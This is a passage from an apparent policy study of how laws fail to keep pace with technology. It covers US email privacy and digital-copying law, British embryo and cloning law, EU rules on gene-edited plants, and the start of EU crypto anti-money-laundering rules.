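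The facts of *Warshak* make it hard to read the ruling as a response to webmail overtaking the law. Warshak used email much as people had in 1986, downloading his messages to his own computer, and NuVox normally deleted its copies. The copies in the case existed only because the government had asked for them, and the oldest were about three months old when the subpoena arrived, so the 180-day line cannot have exposed them. The post-office comparison would have been just as good in 1987. By the time of the ruling, however, more of people's lives passed through email, as the judges stressed, and courts were more willing to extend the Constitution to it. The ruling removed a rule that technology had made obsolete, but it did so by rejecting the assumption about privacy behind the whole lower level of protection Congress had created.

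The decision binds courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but large providers such as Google began to insist on warrants for the contents of messages everywhere. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the Justice Department began using warrants for email in all criminal cases soon after the ruling and made this official policy in 2013. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on stored email, but in 2018 it required a warrant for long-term phone location records, which investigators had been getting under the same Act.

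These repairs have limits. The Justice Department can change its policy, which does not bind state or local police. A policy for criminal cases also does not settle what civil investigators may do. Agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, cannot get warrants.

### Why reform stalled

By 2015 the Justice Department had conceded that there was "no principled basis" for treating newer and older email differently, or for giving opened mail less protection than unopened mail. It objected to a general warrant rule because of its effect on civil cases. In one example, a landlord sends racist text messages and then denies that the account is his. If the tenants have deleted the messages, the provider may be the only one that still has them, and a civil rights lawyer cannot get a warrant. When a polluting company goes bankrupt, its cloud provider may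 also hold the only copies of its email.

Stevens (2000) records in *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000 (H.R. 5018)* that the House Judiciary Committee approved an earlier bill to revise the Act in September 2000. The bill never became law. Congress amended ECPA substantially in 1994 and 2001 but left the 180-day threshold unchanged both times.

The strongest attempt to change the law was the Email Privacy Act, which required a warrant for the contents of email regardless of its age or whether the recipient had opened it. The bill had over 300 cosponsors in the House. NAAUSA, an association of federal prosecutors, objected in its *ECPA Policy Statement* that the bill would require the government to notify people about searches and lacked exceptions police needed, but it did not argue for keeping the 180-day rule. The committee's final version dropped the notice requirement and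 still allowed subpoenas for email that companies held on their own systems. The committee approved it 28–0, and the House passed it 419–0 on 27 April 2016 (Shackford, 2016, *House Passes Bill Requiring Search Warrants to Access Your Old Emails*).

The bill then failed in the Senate without a vote. Senators proposed amendments in committee, including one to let the FBI demand more records of people's internet use without a judge's approval, and the sponsors withdrew the bill rather than accept them. House members reintroduced it on 9 January 2017, according to the Workplace Privacy Report, and the House passed it again the next month. The House Rules Committee (2018) published the same warrant rule as an amendment to the annual defence bill. None of these proposals became law. A 2026 version of the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* still requires a warrant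 only for messages in storage "for one hundred and eighty days or less".

### How long a law outlasts its fit

The response lag and the proposal-to-application time both end on the day a law takes effect, so they don't measure what happened to ECPA afterward. That requires another interval, from the date a law stops fitting the technology to the date the legislature fixes or repeals it. If that interval began when Gmail arrived, the 180-day rule fitted for about 17 years and has been out of date for more than 22.

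How long the rule has been obsolete depends on the starting date, which is a matter of judgement. It is 30 years counting from Hotmail and 11 counting from the Justice Department's concession. The end date depends on what counts as a repair. *Warshak* came less than seven years after Gmail, and the Justice Department's policy about nine years after it, so counting from Gmail, the rule was obsolete for under a decade in most criminal investigations. Judged by the statute alone, it is still obsolete.

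The leasing rules in the Telecommunications Act also became outdated, but Congress had let the FCC drop requirements that were no longer necessary, and the agency did so. No regulator has that power over the 180-day rule. Congress wrote the number into the statute, so only Congress can change it, and a 419–0 vote in the House was not enough. The court's ruling may have helped the rule survive. Once the big providers were insisting on warrants, the rule did few people any harm they would notice, and senators had less reason to settle the argument over civil investigators.

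## US copyright laws for digital copying, 1992 and 1998

Congress passed two laws on digital copying in the 1990s, and each began to apply about 15 months after the first bill. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 dealt with a kind of tape recorder that few Americans bought. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects online services whose users break copyright, and websites still follow its procedures.

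### A law for digital tape

Electronics companies began selling digital audio tape (DAT) recorders in Japan in 1987. With older analogue recorders, each copy of a copy sounded a little worse. Digital copies were identical to the source, even when made from other copies, so record companies feared that home taping would destroy their sales.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the Napster case in 2000, describes the dispute that followed. In 1984 the Supreme Court had allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later. Electronics companies argued that the ruling also covered music, and the music industry disagreed. In 1990 songwriters and music publishers sued Sony, which had started selling DAT recorders in the United States. The two industries then negotiated a compromise and took it to Congress in 1991.

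Under the Act, manufacturers had to build a copy-limiting system into every digital audio recorder. The system let owners make any number of copies of a CD but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers also paid a levy of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media. The U.S. Code's *Title 17* sets a minimum levy of $1 per recorder and a maximum of $8, which rises to $12 for a unit that combines several recorders. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of 2002 and 2003 Digital Audio Recording Royalty Funds* (2005) explains that the money is split between two funds, one for sound recordings and one for the songs themselves. In return, nobody could sue manufacturers for selling the recorders or consumers for taping music non-commercially.

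President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 28 October 1992, and it took effect that day. The response lag was a little over five years.

Congress deliberately left computers out of the Act, which covers a machine only if its maker designed or marketed the recording function mainly for copying music. The Senate committee knew that computers could copy music, but it wrote that "the typical personal computer would not fall within the definition". A participant in the negotiations said the computer industry would have fought the bill if it had covered computers. The omission looked harmless in 1992, when a single CD held as much data as hundreds of floppy disks.

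DAT caught on in recording studios but not in homes. Manufacturers had kept it out of American shops until 1990 because they feared lawsuits, so the dispute that led to the Act probably contributed to its failure with home users. Two rival formats, Philips's digital compact cassette and Sony's MiniDisc, went on sale around the time the Act took effect. Philips discontinued its cassette in 1996, and MiniDisc sold well in Japan but not in the United States.

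The levy applied to only some recordable CDs. Shops sold "music" discs, which carried the levy, alongside nearly identical "data" discs, which did not. People copying music on a computer could use the data discs. By 2016 the levy brought in too little to cover the cost of managing and distributing it, according to the Copyright Royalty Board. The U.S. Copyright Office still tells manufacturers on its *DART* page to file accounts every quarter.

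### Why an MP3 player fell outside the Act

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable player about the size of an audio cassette. It held about an hour of music as MP3 files, which are roughly a twelfth of the size of the original recordings. Users copied the files from a computer through a cable. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued to stop sales because the Rio had no copy-limiting system and Diamond had paid no levy. The trial judge refused to block sales while the case continued, and the RIAA appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Judge O’Scannlain, in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), worked through the Act's definitions for the court:

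1. The copy-limiting rule and the levy apply only to a "digital audio recording device". Such a device must be able to copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission.
2. A digital musical recording is an object, such as a CD, that holds only sounds and material incidental to them. Congress expressly excluded objects that hold computer programs.
3. The Rio copies from a computer's hard drive, which holds programs and databases as well as songs. A hard drive is therefore not a digital musical recording, so the Rio does not copy one directly.
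4. A transmission is a communication to the public, such as a radio broadcast. A cable between a computer and a Rio does not carry one.
5. The RIAA argued that someone could record a song from the radio, put it on a computer and move it to a Rio, which would be copying a transmission "indirectly". The judges replied that on this reading the Act would restrict second-hand copies of a broadcast but not recordings made straight from the radio, which made no sense.

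The trial judge had rejected this reading of the definitions because any manufacturer could then escape the Act by passing music through a computer, which would "effectively eviscerate" it. O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". He added that the copy-limiting system would have been useless in a Rio. MP3 files generally carry no copyright codes, and the system treats music without codes as an original that anyone may copy. The Rio also could not send its files to another machine. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit reached the same result for car stereos that copy CDs onto built-in hard drives.

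On the five-way test, the Act was already obsolete in October 1992 under answer (b), because it targeted machines that never spread. Answer (a), that it left out the main new form of the technology, did not yet apply, since hardly anyone copied music on a computer that year. By October 1997, students were turning CDs into MP3 files and trading them online, so both answers applied.

The pacing problem explains only part of this failure. Expecting tape to succeed was a bad business forecast, much like the one behind open video systems. The drafters left out computers to get the computer industry's consent, and they would still have had to negotiate with that industry if they had foreseen MP3 files.

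### The DMCA's four protected services

Congress took a different approach to the internet. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so a company that carried or stored its users' files could still face ruinous lawsuits. *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020), the U.S. Copyright Office's review of that section of the DMCA, describes a 1993 case in which a subscriber uploaded *Playboy* photographs to a small computer bulletin board. The operator said he had deleted them as soon as he found out, but the court held him liable because copyright infringement does not require intent. Lawmakers worried that such rulings would discourage investment in the internet.

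House members introduced a bill to limit this liability in July 1997, and President Clinton signed the DMCA on 28 October 1998. The limits took effect at once. If the response lag starts with the first companies selling dial-up internet access to the public, in 1989, it was about nine years. Section 512 protects four activities, known as safe harbours:

- carrying data between users, as an internet provider does (a "conduit");
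- storing temporary copies to speed up the network ("caching");
- storing material that users post ("hosting");
- pointing people to material elsewhere, as a search engine does ("linking").

Under the 1998 law, a company that meets certain conditions owes no damages for its users' infringement. To qualify, every service must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and all except services that only transmit data must also respond to takedown notices.

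A copyright owner starts the process by sending the host a notice that identifies the work and the location of the infringing copy. The host promptly removes the copy and notifies the user who posted it. If the user swears that the removal was a mistake, the host must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues first. Hosts do not have to search for infringing material, but they must remove it if they know about it or if the infringement is obvious.

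### Napster

Napster appeared in June 1999, less than eight months after the DMCA took effect. Its users kept MP3 files on their own computers. When they logged on, Napster's software sent the file names to one of about 150 company servers, which combined them into a searchable index. When a user picked a song, the server supplied the address of a computer that had it, and the file travelled over the internet from that computer to the user's without passing through Napster's servers. Record companies sued Napster in December 1999.

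Napster fit none of the four categories well. It did not cache or host songs. It argued that it was a conduit, but Judge Patel, in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000), rejected this because the protection covers material that travels "through" a provider's system, and Napster had insisted that the files bypassed its servers. Its index more closely resembled linking, but Napster had not relied on that category in its motion. Patel also doubted that Napster was serious about barring repeat infringers. It had no written policy until two months after the lawsuit began, and an expert for the record companies had easily rejoined the service under a new identity.

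In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit held in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* that Napster was probably liable to the record companies because it knew of specific infringing files and had not blocked them, and because it stood to profit from copying that it could have policed. Up to 87% of the files on Napster may have been under copyright, and the RIAA had told the company about more than 12,000 infringing files.

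Napster also claimed the immunity that the 1992 Act gives to home tapers. The Justice Department opposed this claim in its brief, arguing that Congress had granted the immunity in exchange for the levy and the copy-limiting system, neither of which applied to computers. The court agreed that the Act does not cover downloading MP3 files to hard drives, so the loophole that had protected the Rio left Napster's users without immunity.

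The judges left the DMCA question for trial, including whether Napster counted as a linking service. They also narrowed the order against the company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Cases in the Courts*, the original order had put the entire burden of preventing infringement on Napster. The service shut down in July 2001 and the company went bankrupt the next year, so no trial settled how the safe harbours applied to it.

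Later file-sharing programs such as Kazaa had no central index like Napster's, so copyright owners had even less to take down. In December 2003 the D.C. Circuit ruled that record companies could not use the DMCA's subpoena procedure to make Verizon, an internet provider, name customers who shared files. The procedure required a takedown notice, but Verizon could not remove files stored on its customers' computers.

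The safe harbours get answer (e), "it fitted", for October 1998, because they covered the main online services, which were internet providers, web hosts and search engines. October 2003 is harder to grade. File sharing was by then the main way people copied music illegally, and the takedown process could not reach it, which suggests (a). But Congress was regulating online services, and most of those still fitted one of the four categories, so on balance the answer is still (e), although file sharing was a serious gap.

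### Why the DMCA lasted longer

The 1992 Act applied to a kind of machine, defined by what its maker sold it for and the kind of object it copied from. Once people could copy music on a general-purpose computer, the Act had almost nothing left to regulate. The DMCA applied to what a company does with other people's material, so YouTube and Facebook could use its hosting rules although neither existed in 1998. This supports technology-neutral drafting only to a limited extent, because Congress also assumed in the DMCA that infringing material would sit on some company's computer, where that company could delete it. File sharing broke that assumption within a year.

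Industry bargaining also affected what the laws covered. In 1992 the computer industry got computers, the most important copying machines, left out of the law. In 1998 internet companies wanted to be covered because the law protected them from lawsuits.

### The case that the DMCA is out of date

The strongest evidence against the DMCA is the volume of takedown notices. According to the Copyright Office, Google received notices about fewer than three million web addresses between 1998 and 2010, and about 882 million in 2017 alone. Removed files often reappear. Disney sent one file-storage site 35,000 notices about *The Avengers* in three months, and the film was still on the site. Copyright owners call this "whack-a-mole", and small creators without automated tools suffer most.

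The Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the balance Congress had intended was "tilted askew". It objected that courts had extended the hosting protection to many activities merely related to storage. The wait before a host restores material seemed too long for users whose lawful posts had disappeared and too short for owners who needed to prepare a lawsuit. Some of the rules on what a notice must contain were becoming obsolete, and the Office asked Congress for the power to set them by regulation. YouTube and other big platforms had also built their own systems for matching and licensing copyrighted works, so they now handle much of the copying on their sites outside the statutory process.

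Online services told the Office that section 512 was a success and had let them grow without crippling lawsuits. The Office could not settle the dispute with data, since private companies hold most of the records. It received over 92,000 public responses, but more than 94% of them largely followed a template. It recommended adjustments rather than wholesale change. The five-way test would still classify the safe harbours as (e) today, because it has no category for a procedure that covers the right services but cannot keep up with the volume.

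In March 2026 the Supreme Court also weakened the safe harbours. Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who shared files, and argued that it kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). An appeals court ordered a new decision on damages but upheld part of the verdict. The Supreme Court reversed that part, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026). To prove intent, copyright owners must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept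 a broader test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's decision upends decades of lower-court rulings that had treated knowledge of infringement as enough for contributory liability. The Napster ruling was one of these, though a court today might still find that Napster had tailored its service to infringement.

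The decision makes the DMCA's safe harbour less useful because it reduces the liability that the safe harbour protects against. Internet providers closed repeat infringers' accounts to keep their protection, and they now have much less reason to do so. Hosts and search engines still have some reason to answer notices, since they can be liable if they profit from infringement that they have the power to stop, though ignoring a notice is less risky for them than it was before the ruling.

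## British embryo law and European rules on genetically modified organisms

Congress tied the Audio Home Recording Act to a type of machine, and legislators in Britain and the European Union made a similar mistake by tying two biotechnology laws to particular techniques. In 1990 the British Parliament wrote rules for embryos made by fertilisation, and in 1997 scientists announced a sheep that had grown from an unfertilised egg. In 2001 the EU exempted plants bred by "mutagenesis" (deliberately causing mutations) from most of its rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). At the time, breeders caused mutations by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, but a decade later gene editing let them choose where a mutation would go. Courts ruled that the old laws covered both new techniques. British scientists and legislators welcomed the British ruling, while the EU has passed a new regulation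 to undo much of the European one.

### An embryo "where fertilisation is complete"

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham in July 1978. Other couples could get the treatment from 1980, when its developers, Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards, opened a clinic near Cambridge. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules, and it reported in 1984. According to *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (Jackson, 2024), the committee's members disagreed about when life began and asked instead how people should treat an embryo, and what limits would reassure the public while protecting scientists from private prosecutions.

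Ministers published their plans in 1987 and a bill in November 1989. Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, and its main controls took effect on 1 August 1991. The response lag was 13 years from Louise Brown's birth, or about 11 from the opening of the clinic. The clinic's opening is the better starting point because the birth was still an experiment. The proposal-to-application time, counted from the bill, was only about 20 months.

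Parliament set up a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from it. The Act bars the Authority from licensing anyone to keep an embryo after the appearance of the "primitive streak", a line of cells that marks where the body will form. The law assumes the streak has appeared by day 14. The Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and it also counted eggs in the process of fertilisation.

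The Act fitted the technology when it took effect (answer (e) on the five-way test), because every human embryo in a laboratory came from an egg and a sperm. The answer was the same in August 1996. Dolly the sheep was then four weeks old, but her makers had not announced her, and nobody had cloned a human embryo.

### Dolly and the emergency law of 2001

The Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. Pattinson and Kind (2017) explain in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* that the institute's scientists removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg. They used electricity to fuse the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, then chemical signals to make it develop. The method, which lawyers call cell nuclear replacement, needs no sperm.

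In 1990 Parliament tried to prevent cloning by barring the Authority from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from another cell. *Never mind the law on cloning*, from the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that explains genetics and fertility science to the public, points out that the ban did not strictly apply to the Roslin scientists' method because they had started with an egg. Parliament's omission was only partly a failure to predict the future, since the Danish scientist Steen Willadsen had already produced lambs in 1986 by fusing cells from sheep embryos with unfertilised eggs. Dolly was new because her DNA came from an adult.

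Officials acted as though the Act covered the new method. The Authority soon announced that cloning needed a licence and that it would not grant one for making babies. In January 2001 Parliament finished approving regulations that allowed stem-cell research on embryos, and ministers understood these to cover cloned embryos too, according to Klotzko's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain*.

The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group that opposed cloning and destructive research on embryos, went to court to argue that the Act did not cover cloning. It hoped that a win would leave cloning unregulated and force Parliament to ban it completely. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed. Mr Justice Crane read the definition literally and held that a cloned embryo could not be one "where fertilisation is complete".

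No licence was therefore needed to try to clone a baby, so the Authority could not prevent it by refusing one. According to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), ministers introduced a bill in the House of Lords on 21 November, the Commons passed it in a single day, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. Under the Act, anyone who placed in a woman an embryo "created other than by fertilisation", in the notes' words, faced up to ten years in prison.

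Parliament drafted the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 well for a law written in a hurry. The Act named no cloning method, so it covered every way of making an embryo without fertilisation, including methods nobody had yet invented. But it only banned placing such an embryo in a woman. Until the Court of Appeal overturned Crane's ruling on 18 January 2002, British scientists could have cloned human embryos for research with no licence and no 14-day limit.

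### The House of Lords ruling

On 13 March 2003, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the Court of Appeal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, a case brought by Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance. All five judges sided with the government.

Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had passed the Act to protect live human embryos outside the body. It had assumed they came from fertilisation, so the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" did not exclude embryos made in another way. He decided that cloned embryos were the same kind of thing as the embryos Parliament had in mind. He wrote that judges cannot apply an Act about dogs to cats, but they can apply it to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog. Nobody could say whether Parliament would have permitted or banned cloning if it had known about it, but he was sure that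 it would not have left the technique unregulated.

The Alliance also argued that if cloned embryos did fall within the Act, then its ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus should apply to them, which would make all cloning illegal. The judges rejected this because the method replaces the nucleus of an egg, not an embryo.

*Never mind the law on cloning* describes the difficulty with the judges' decision to read the definition loosely and the ban strictly, which produced the licensing system that ministers wanted. Reading both clauses strictly would have left cloning unregulated, while reading both according to Parliament's general aims might well have led them to ban it. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, from the same charity, objects that the ruling dismisses the difference between sexual and asexual reproduction and would cover any embryo that scientists might devise.

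Lord Bingham took his test from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in an earlier case about abortion. *Applying Laws Across Time*, a 2024 law article, uses that case to show how far judges will go in applying a law to later technology. A 1967 law allowed abortions by a doctor, and at the time doctors performed all of them surgically. In 1971 a safer method appeared, in which nurses gave a drug over 18 to 30 hours under a doctor's supervision. The Lords held by 3–2 that the nurses were acting legally, and Wilberforce protested that "this is not construction: it is rewriting".

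The article argues that the wording of the 1990 Act likewise did not cover cloned embryos. Judges who treat a law as if Parliament had worded it differently are changing it, even if they call this interpretation, and the change usually applies retroactively. A scientist who relied on the Act's definition and cloned a human embryo without a licence in 2000 would have learned in 2003 that this had been a crime. Apparently nobody was in that position, which made the ruling easier to accept.

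According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, legislators and scientists greeted the ruling with "a huge sigh of relief". The Authority licensed a team in Newcastle to clone human embryos for research in 2004. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* dropped the reference to completed fertilisation and extended the definition of an embryo to eggs undergoing any other process that can produce one. It also replaced the 2001 Act with a rule that doctors may place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. This must come from an egg and a sperm, and nobody may have altered its DNA or added cells to it. Ministers can make an exception to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and did so in 2015.

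These changes took effect on 1 October 2009. If the definition became obsolete when Roslin announced Dolly, the courts took six years to fix it and Parliament took more than twelve. The delay did little harm because cloning human embryos turned out to be very difficult.

### The EU's exemption for older mutation methods

In March 2001 the EU replaced its 1990 rules on releasing GMOs into the environment with Directive 2001/18, which member states had to apply by 17 October 2002. The Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the directive in February 1998, about four years and eight months before that deadline. An American company had put the first GM food, a slow-ripening tomato, on sale in 1994, so the response lag was a little over eight years, although the 1990 rules already covered such crops.

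Under the directive, a GMO is any non-human organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating. Anyone who wants to grow or sell one needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and related laws require labelling and tracing through the food chain. The drafters mostly had transgenic crops in mind, which carry genes from species they could not breed with, such as the bacterial gene that makes some maize poisonous to insects.

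Breeders had already been altering crops for decades by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which caused random mutations throughout the DNA, and growing the few plants that turned out well. The barley Golden Promise, long a favourite of Scotch whisky distillers, was produced with gamma rays. Legislators did not want to put such crops through GMO approval, so they exempted "mutagenesis" in an annex without specifying which methods that covered.

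The directive fitted in October 2002, answer (e), since the GM crops on the market were transgenic, and it still fitted in October 2007. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that the CRISPR system could cut DNA at a chosen place. A short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching sequence, the enzyme cuts there, and the cell often makes a small error when it repairs the cut. Laboratories could order the components from 2013, and scientists edited plants with them that year. The repair error is a mutation, and the finished plant need not contain any foreign DNA. It was therefore unclear whether the directive exempted such plants, and only a court could decide, which is answer (d).

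### The 2018 judgment

The case started with older plants. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups wanted France to ban rapeseed that breeders had made tolerant of herbicides by mutagenesis. They argued that the French exemption for mutagenesis was unlawful. France's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive meant, and it answered on 25 July 2018 in case C-528/16:

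1. Mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so all the plants it produces are GMOs, even those made with the old methods. Only the exemption spares the old ones from the rules.
2. The word "mutagenesis" in the annex does not settle which methods are exempt. But legislators explained in the directive's preamble that they wanted to spare techniques that people had conventionally used in a number of applications and that had a long safety record.
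3. The new methods had no such record. The French judges had reported that their risks might resemble those of inserting foreign genes, and that they let breeders produce altered varieties much faster and in larger numbers.
4. Exempting them would therefore undermine the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment. It would also conflict with the precautionary principle, under which governments can act against a serious risk before science has proved it.
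5. The exemption therefore covers only the older methods. Plants made by methods that appeared, or mostly developed, after 2001 need full GMO approval.

The judges could have decided otherwise. In January 2018 Michal Bobek, the court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule, had advised that the exemption was not limited to methods known in 2001. He thought it could cover new methods of mutagenesis as long as they did not use recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together in a laboratory.

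The ruling ended the uncertainty but left the law a poor fit for the technology. The closest answer on the five-way test is now (a), because the exemption for mutagenesis excludes the main new method. If one breeder uses radiation and another uses CRISPR to delete the same stretch of DNA from the same wheat, the plants can be identical, but only the breeder using CRISPR has to get GMO approval.

### The new regulation on gene-edited plants

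In November 2019 member states asked the Commission to study the problem. Its report, published on 29 April 2021, concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for plants made by some of the new techniques. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) summarises the reasons in its preamble. The approval process could be disproportionate, because scientists already had plenty of evidence about the safety of such plants. The process was also hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can show whether a mutation came from gene editing, older breeding methods or nature.

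The Commission proposed a new law on 5 July 2023 because, according to its page about the legislation, "scientific advances outpaced the existing framework". Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028, because the Commission first has to write detailed rules on how breeders prove that a plant qualifies. Until then, gene-edited plants stay under the old GMO rules.

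The time from proposal to application is therefore five years, and the response lag, counted from 2013, is about 15 years. England, which was bound by the judgment until Britain left the EU system, moved faster. The UK government introduced a bill on "precision-bred" plants and animals in May 2022, and the rules for plants began to apply in November 2025.

The new EU regulation covers two techniques in plants. One is targeted mutagenesis, such as ordinary CRISPR editing. The other is cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or from one that breeders could cross with it. It sorts the plants into two categories. A plant in category 1 is one that could also have arisen naturally or from conventional breeding, and it escapes the GMO rules entirely. For targeted mutagenesis, the limits are:

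- each substitution or insertion can involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, though a deletion can be any length;
- there can be at most three changes in any sequence that codes for a protein;
- there can be at most 20 changes for each copy of the basic set of chromosomes, which allows 40 in a tomato, with two copies, and 120 in bread wheat, with six.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change. They go into category 2 with the more heavily altered plants and still need GMO approval, although the assessment can be lighter.

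The law firm Osborne Clarke calls this a shift from regulating how breeders made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up. That describes only the plants that get into the scheme, because legislators again listed the techniques that qualify. The court's 2018 ruling still applies to anyone who edits a pig or a yeast. Like the American email law with its 180-day threshold, the regulation contains numbers that scientific advances could make outdated, but here the Commission has delegated power to update the criteria. Nobody can tell before July 2028 whether the regulation is obsolete.

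### Why only one ruling lasted

Both courts reasoned in much the same way, looking past the wording to the legislature's protective purpose. A literal reading would have left each new technique outside the law. Crane had shown this for cloning, and the unqualified word "mutagenesis" easily includes gene editing. So the different reactions must be due to what followed from each ruling.

If the Act had not covered cloned embryos, cloning for research would have been unregulated in Britain, which hardly anyone wanted. Covering them gave scientists a regulator that could approve their work. In the EU, edited plants outside the directive would have come under the ordinary rules for new seeds, which already applied to irradiated plants. Including them subjected them to an approval system that few crops had made it through. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize.

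The British ruling also gave cloned embryos the same protection as fertilised ones, whereas the EU ruling treated plants that could be identical differently depending on when the method used to make them was invented. The EU ruling was also harder to enforce. The Authority had a few laboratories to inspect, but European officials would have had to find edited plants among seed and food imports from countries that do not track them. The US Department of Agriculture had announced in March 2018 that it would not regulate edited plants that conventional breeding could have produced.

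Expectations also mattered. The Lords confirmed what British officials had assumed since 1997, but the EU ruling contradicted German and Swedish authorities, which had told developers in 2015 that some edited plants were not GMOs. It also upset seed companies that had the money and motive to lobby for years. The burden of approval was probably the biggest cause, because without it few companies would have cared whether their plants were legally GMOs. However, two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

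Public reaction to the European rules has been mixed. Many environmental and organic farming groups supported the 2018 judgment and think that precaution requires checking new techniques before trusting them. A coalition of 30 agricultural and food organisations welcomed the 2026 regulation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). But opponents complained in a statement published by EUbusiness as *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Food from category 1 plants will not need a GMO label, so it will be harder for shoppers to avoid.

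### Embryo models

The drafters of British embryo law also did not describe embryo models, which scientists can now make from stem cells without egg or sperm. The stem cells, often made by reprogramming skin cells, organise themselves into structures that resemble early embryos. These models could help explain why as many as 70% of embryos never lead to a live birth. They can also show what happens between days 14 and 28, when organs start to form and the law forbids research on real embryos.

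Jackson reports that in 2024 the Authority was working on the assumption that embryo models are not embryos and so fall outside the Act. The amended definition does not settle this, since it defines an embryo only as a live human embryo. Jackson doubts that a court could use *Quintavalle* to bring the models under the Act, because in 2003 nobody disputed that cloned embryos were embryos, whereas most scientists think that models are not. But some expect that an examiner who did not know the models' origin will eventually be unable to tell them from embryos. Lord Bingham's example of an animal that people later regarded as a dog would then support applying the Act to models.

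If embryo models are not legally embryos, researchers need no licence for them and can grow them for as long as they like. It would not even be a crime to place one in a woman's womb, because the 2008 rule forbids placing in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo". Jackson thinks no doctor would try it, since it would be dangerous and a breach of professional duty, but she wants Parliament to close this gap in the law.

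Ministers could extend the law to embryo models without a new Act, because Parliament gave them the power to add to the definition of an embryo. They had not used that power by 2024. Using it would subject models to every rule that applies to embryos, and Jackson expects this to discourage research immediately, much as the 2018 judgment discouraged plant breeders. Some of the rules would make little sense for models, because a model has no day of fertilisation from which to count 14 days, and it can skip the primitive streak and start at a stage equivalent to day 17.

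The Act pushes scientists towards embryo models, which are unregulated. The Authority must refuse a licence for research on embryos if the researchers could do the work without them, so it will have to refuse more projects as models improve.

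## Cryptocurrency law in the European Union and the United States

Legislators in the European Union and the United States took longer to write rules for cryptocurrency than Congress took to write them for digital tape or the early internet. If having more time to study a technology helps drafters, the cryptocurrency laws should fit their technology better than the earlier laws did.

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can use to pay one another without a bank, because a network of computers records who owns each token in a shared ledger, usually a blockchain. The first, bitcoin, appeared in January 2009. Its price fluctuates widely, so in 2014 the company Tether launched a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value, in this case one US dollar. Most stablecoin issuers aim to hold a dollar's worth of assets for every token they sell. Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists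 of programs on blockchains that let people trade, lend and borrow tokens without a bank or broker.

### The 2018 money-laundering rules

EU law requires banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. In July 2016 the European Commission proposed extending these duties to some crypto businesses because it feared that terrorists could use these businesses to move money unnoticed. Member states had to apply the resulting law, *Directive (EU) 2018/843*, by 10 January 2020, three and a half years after the proposal and eleven years after bitcoin appeared.

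The directive covered both exchanges that swapped crypto for ordinary money and "custodian wallet providers", which look after customers' private keys, the secret codes that let someone spend coins. Legislators acknowledged in the preamble that "a large part of the virtual currency environment will remain anonymous", because people could trade without such firms.

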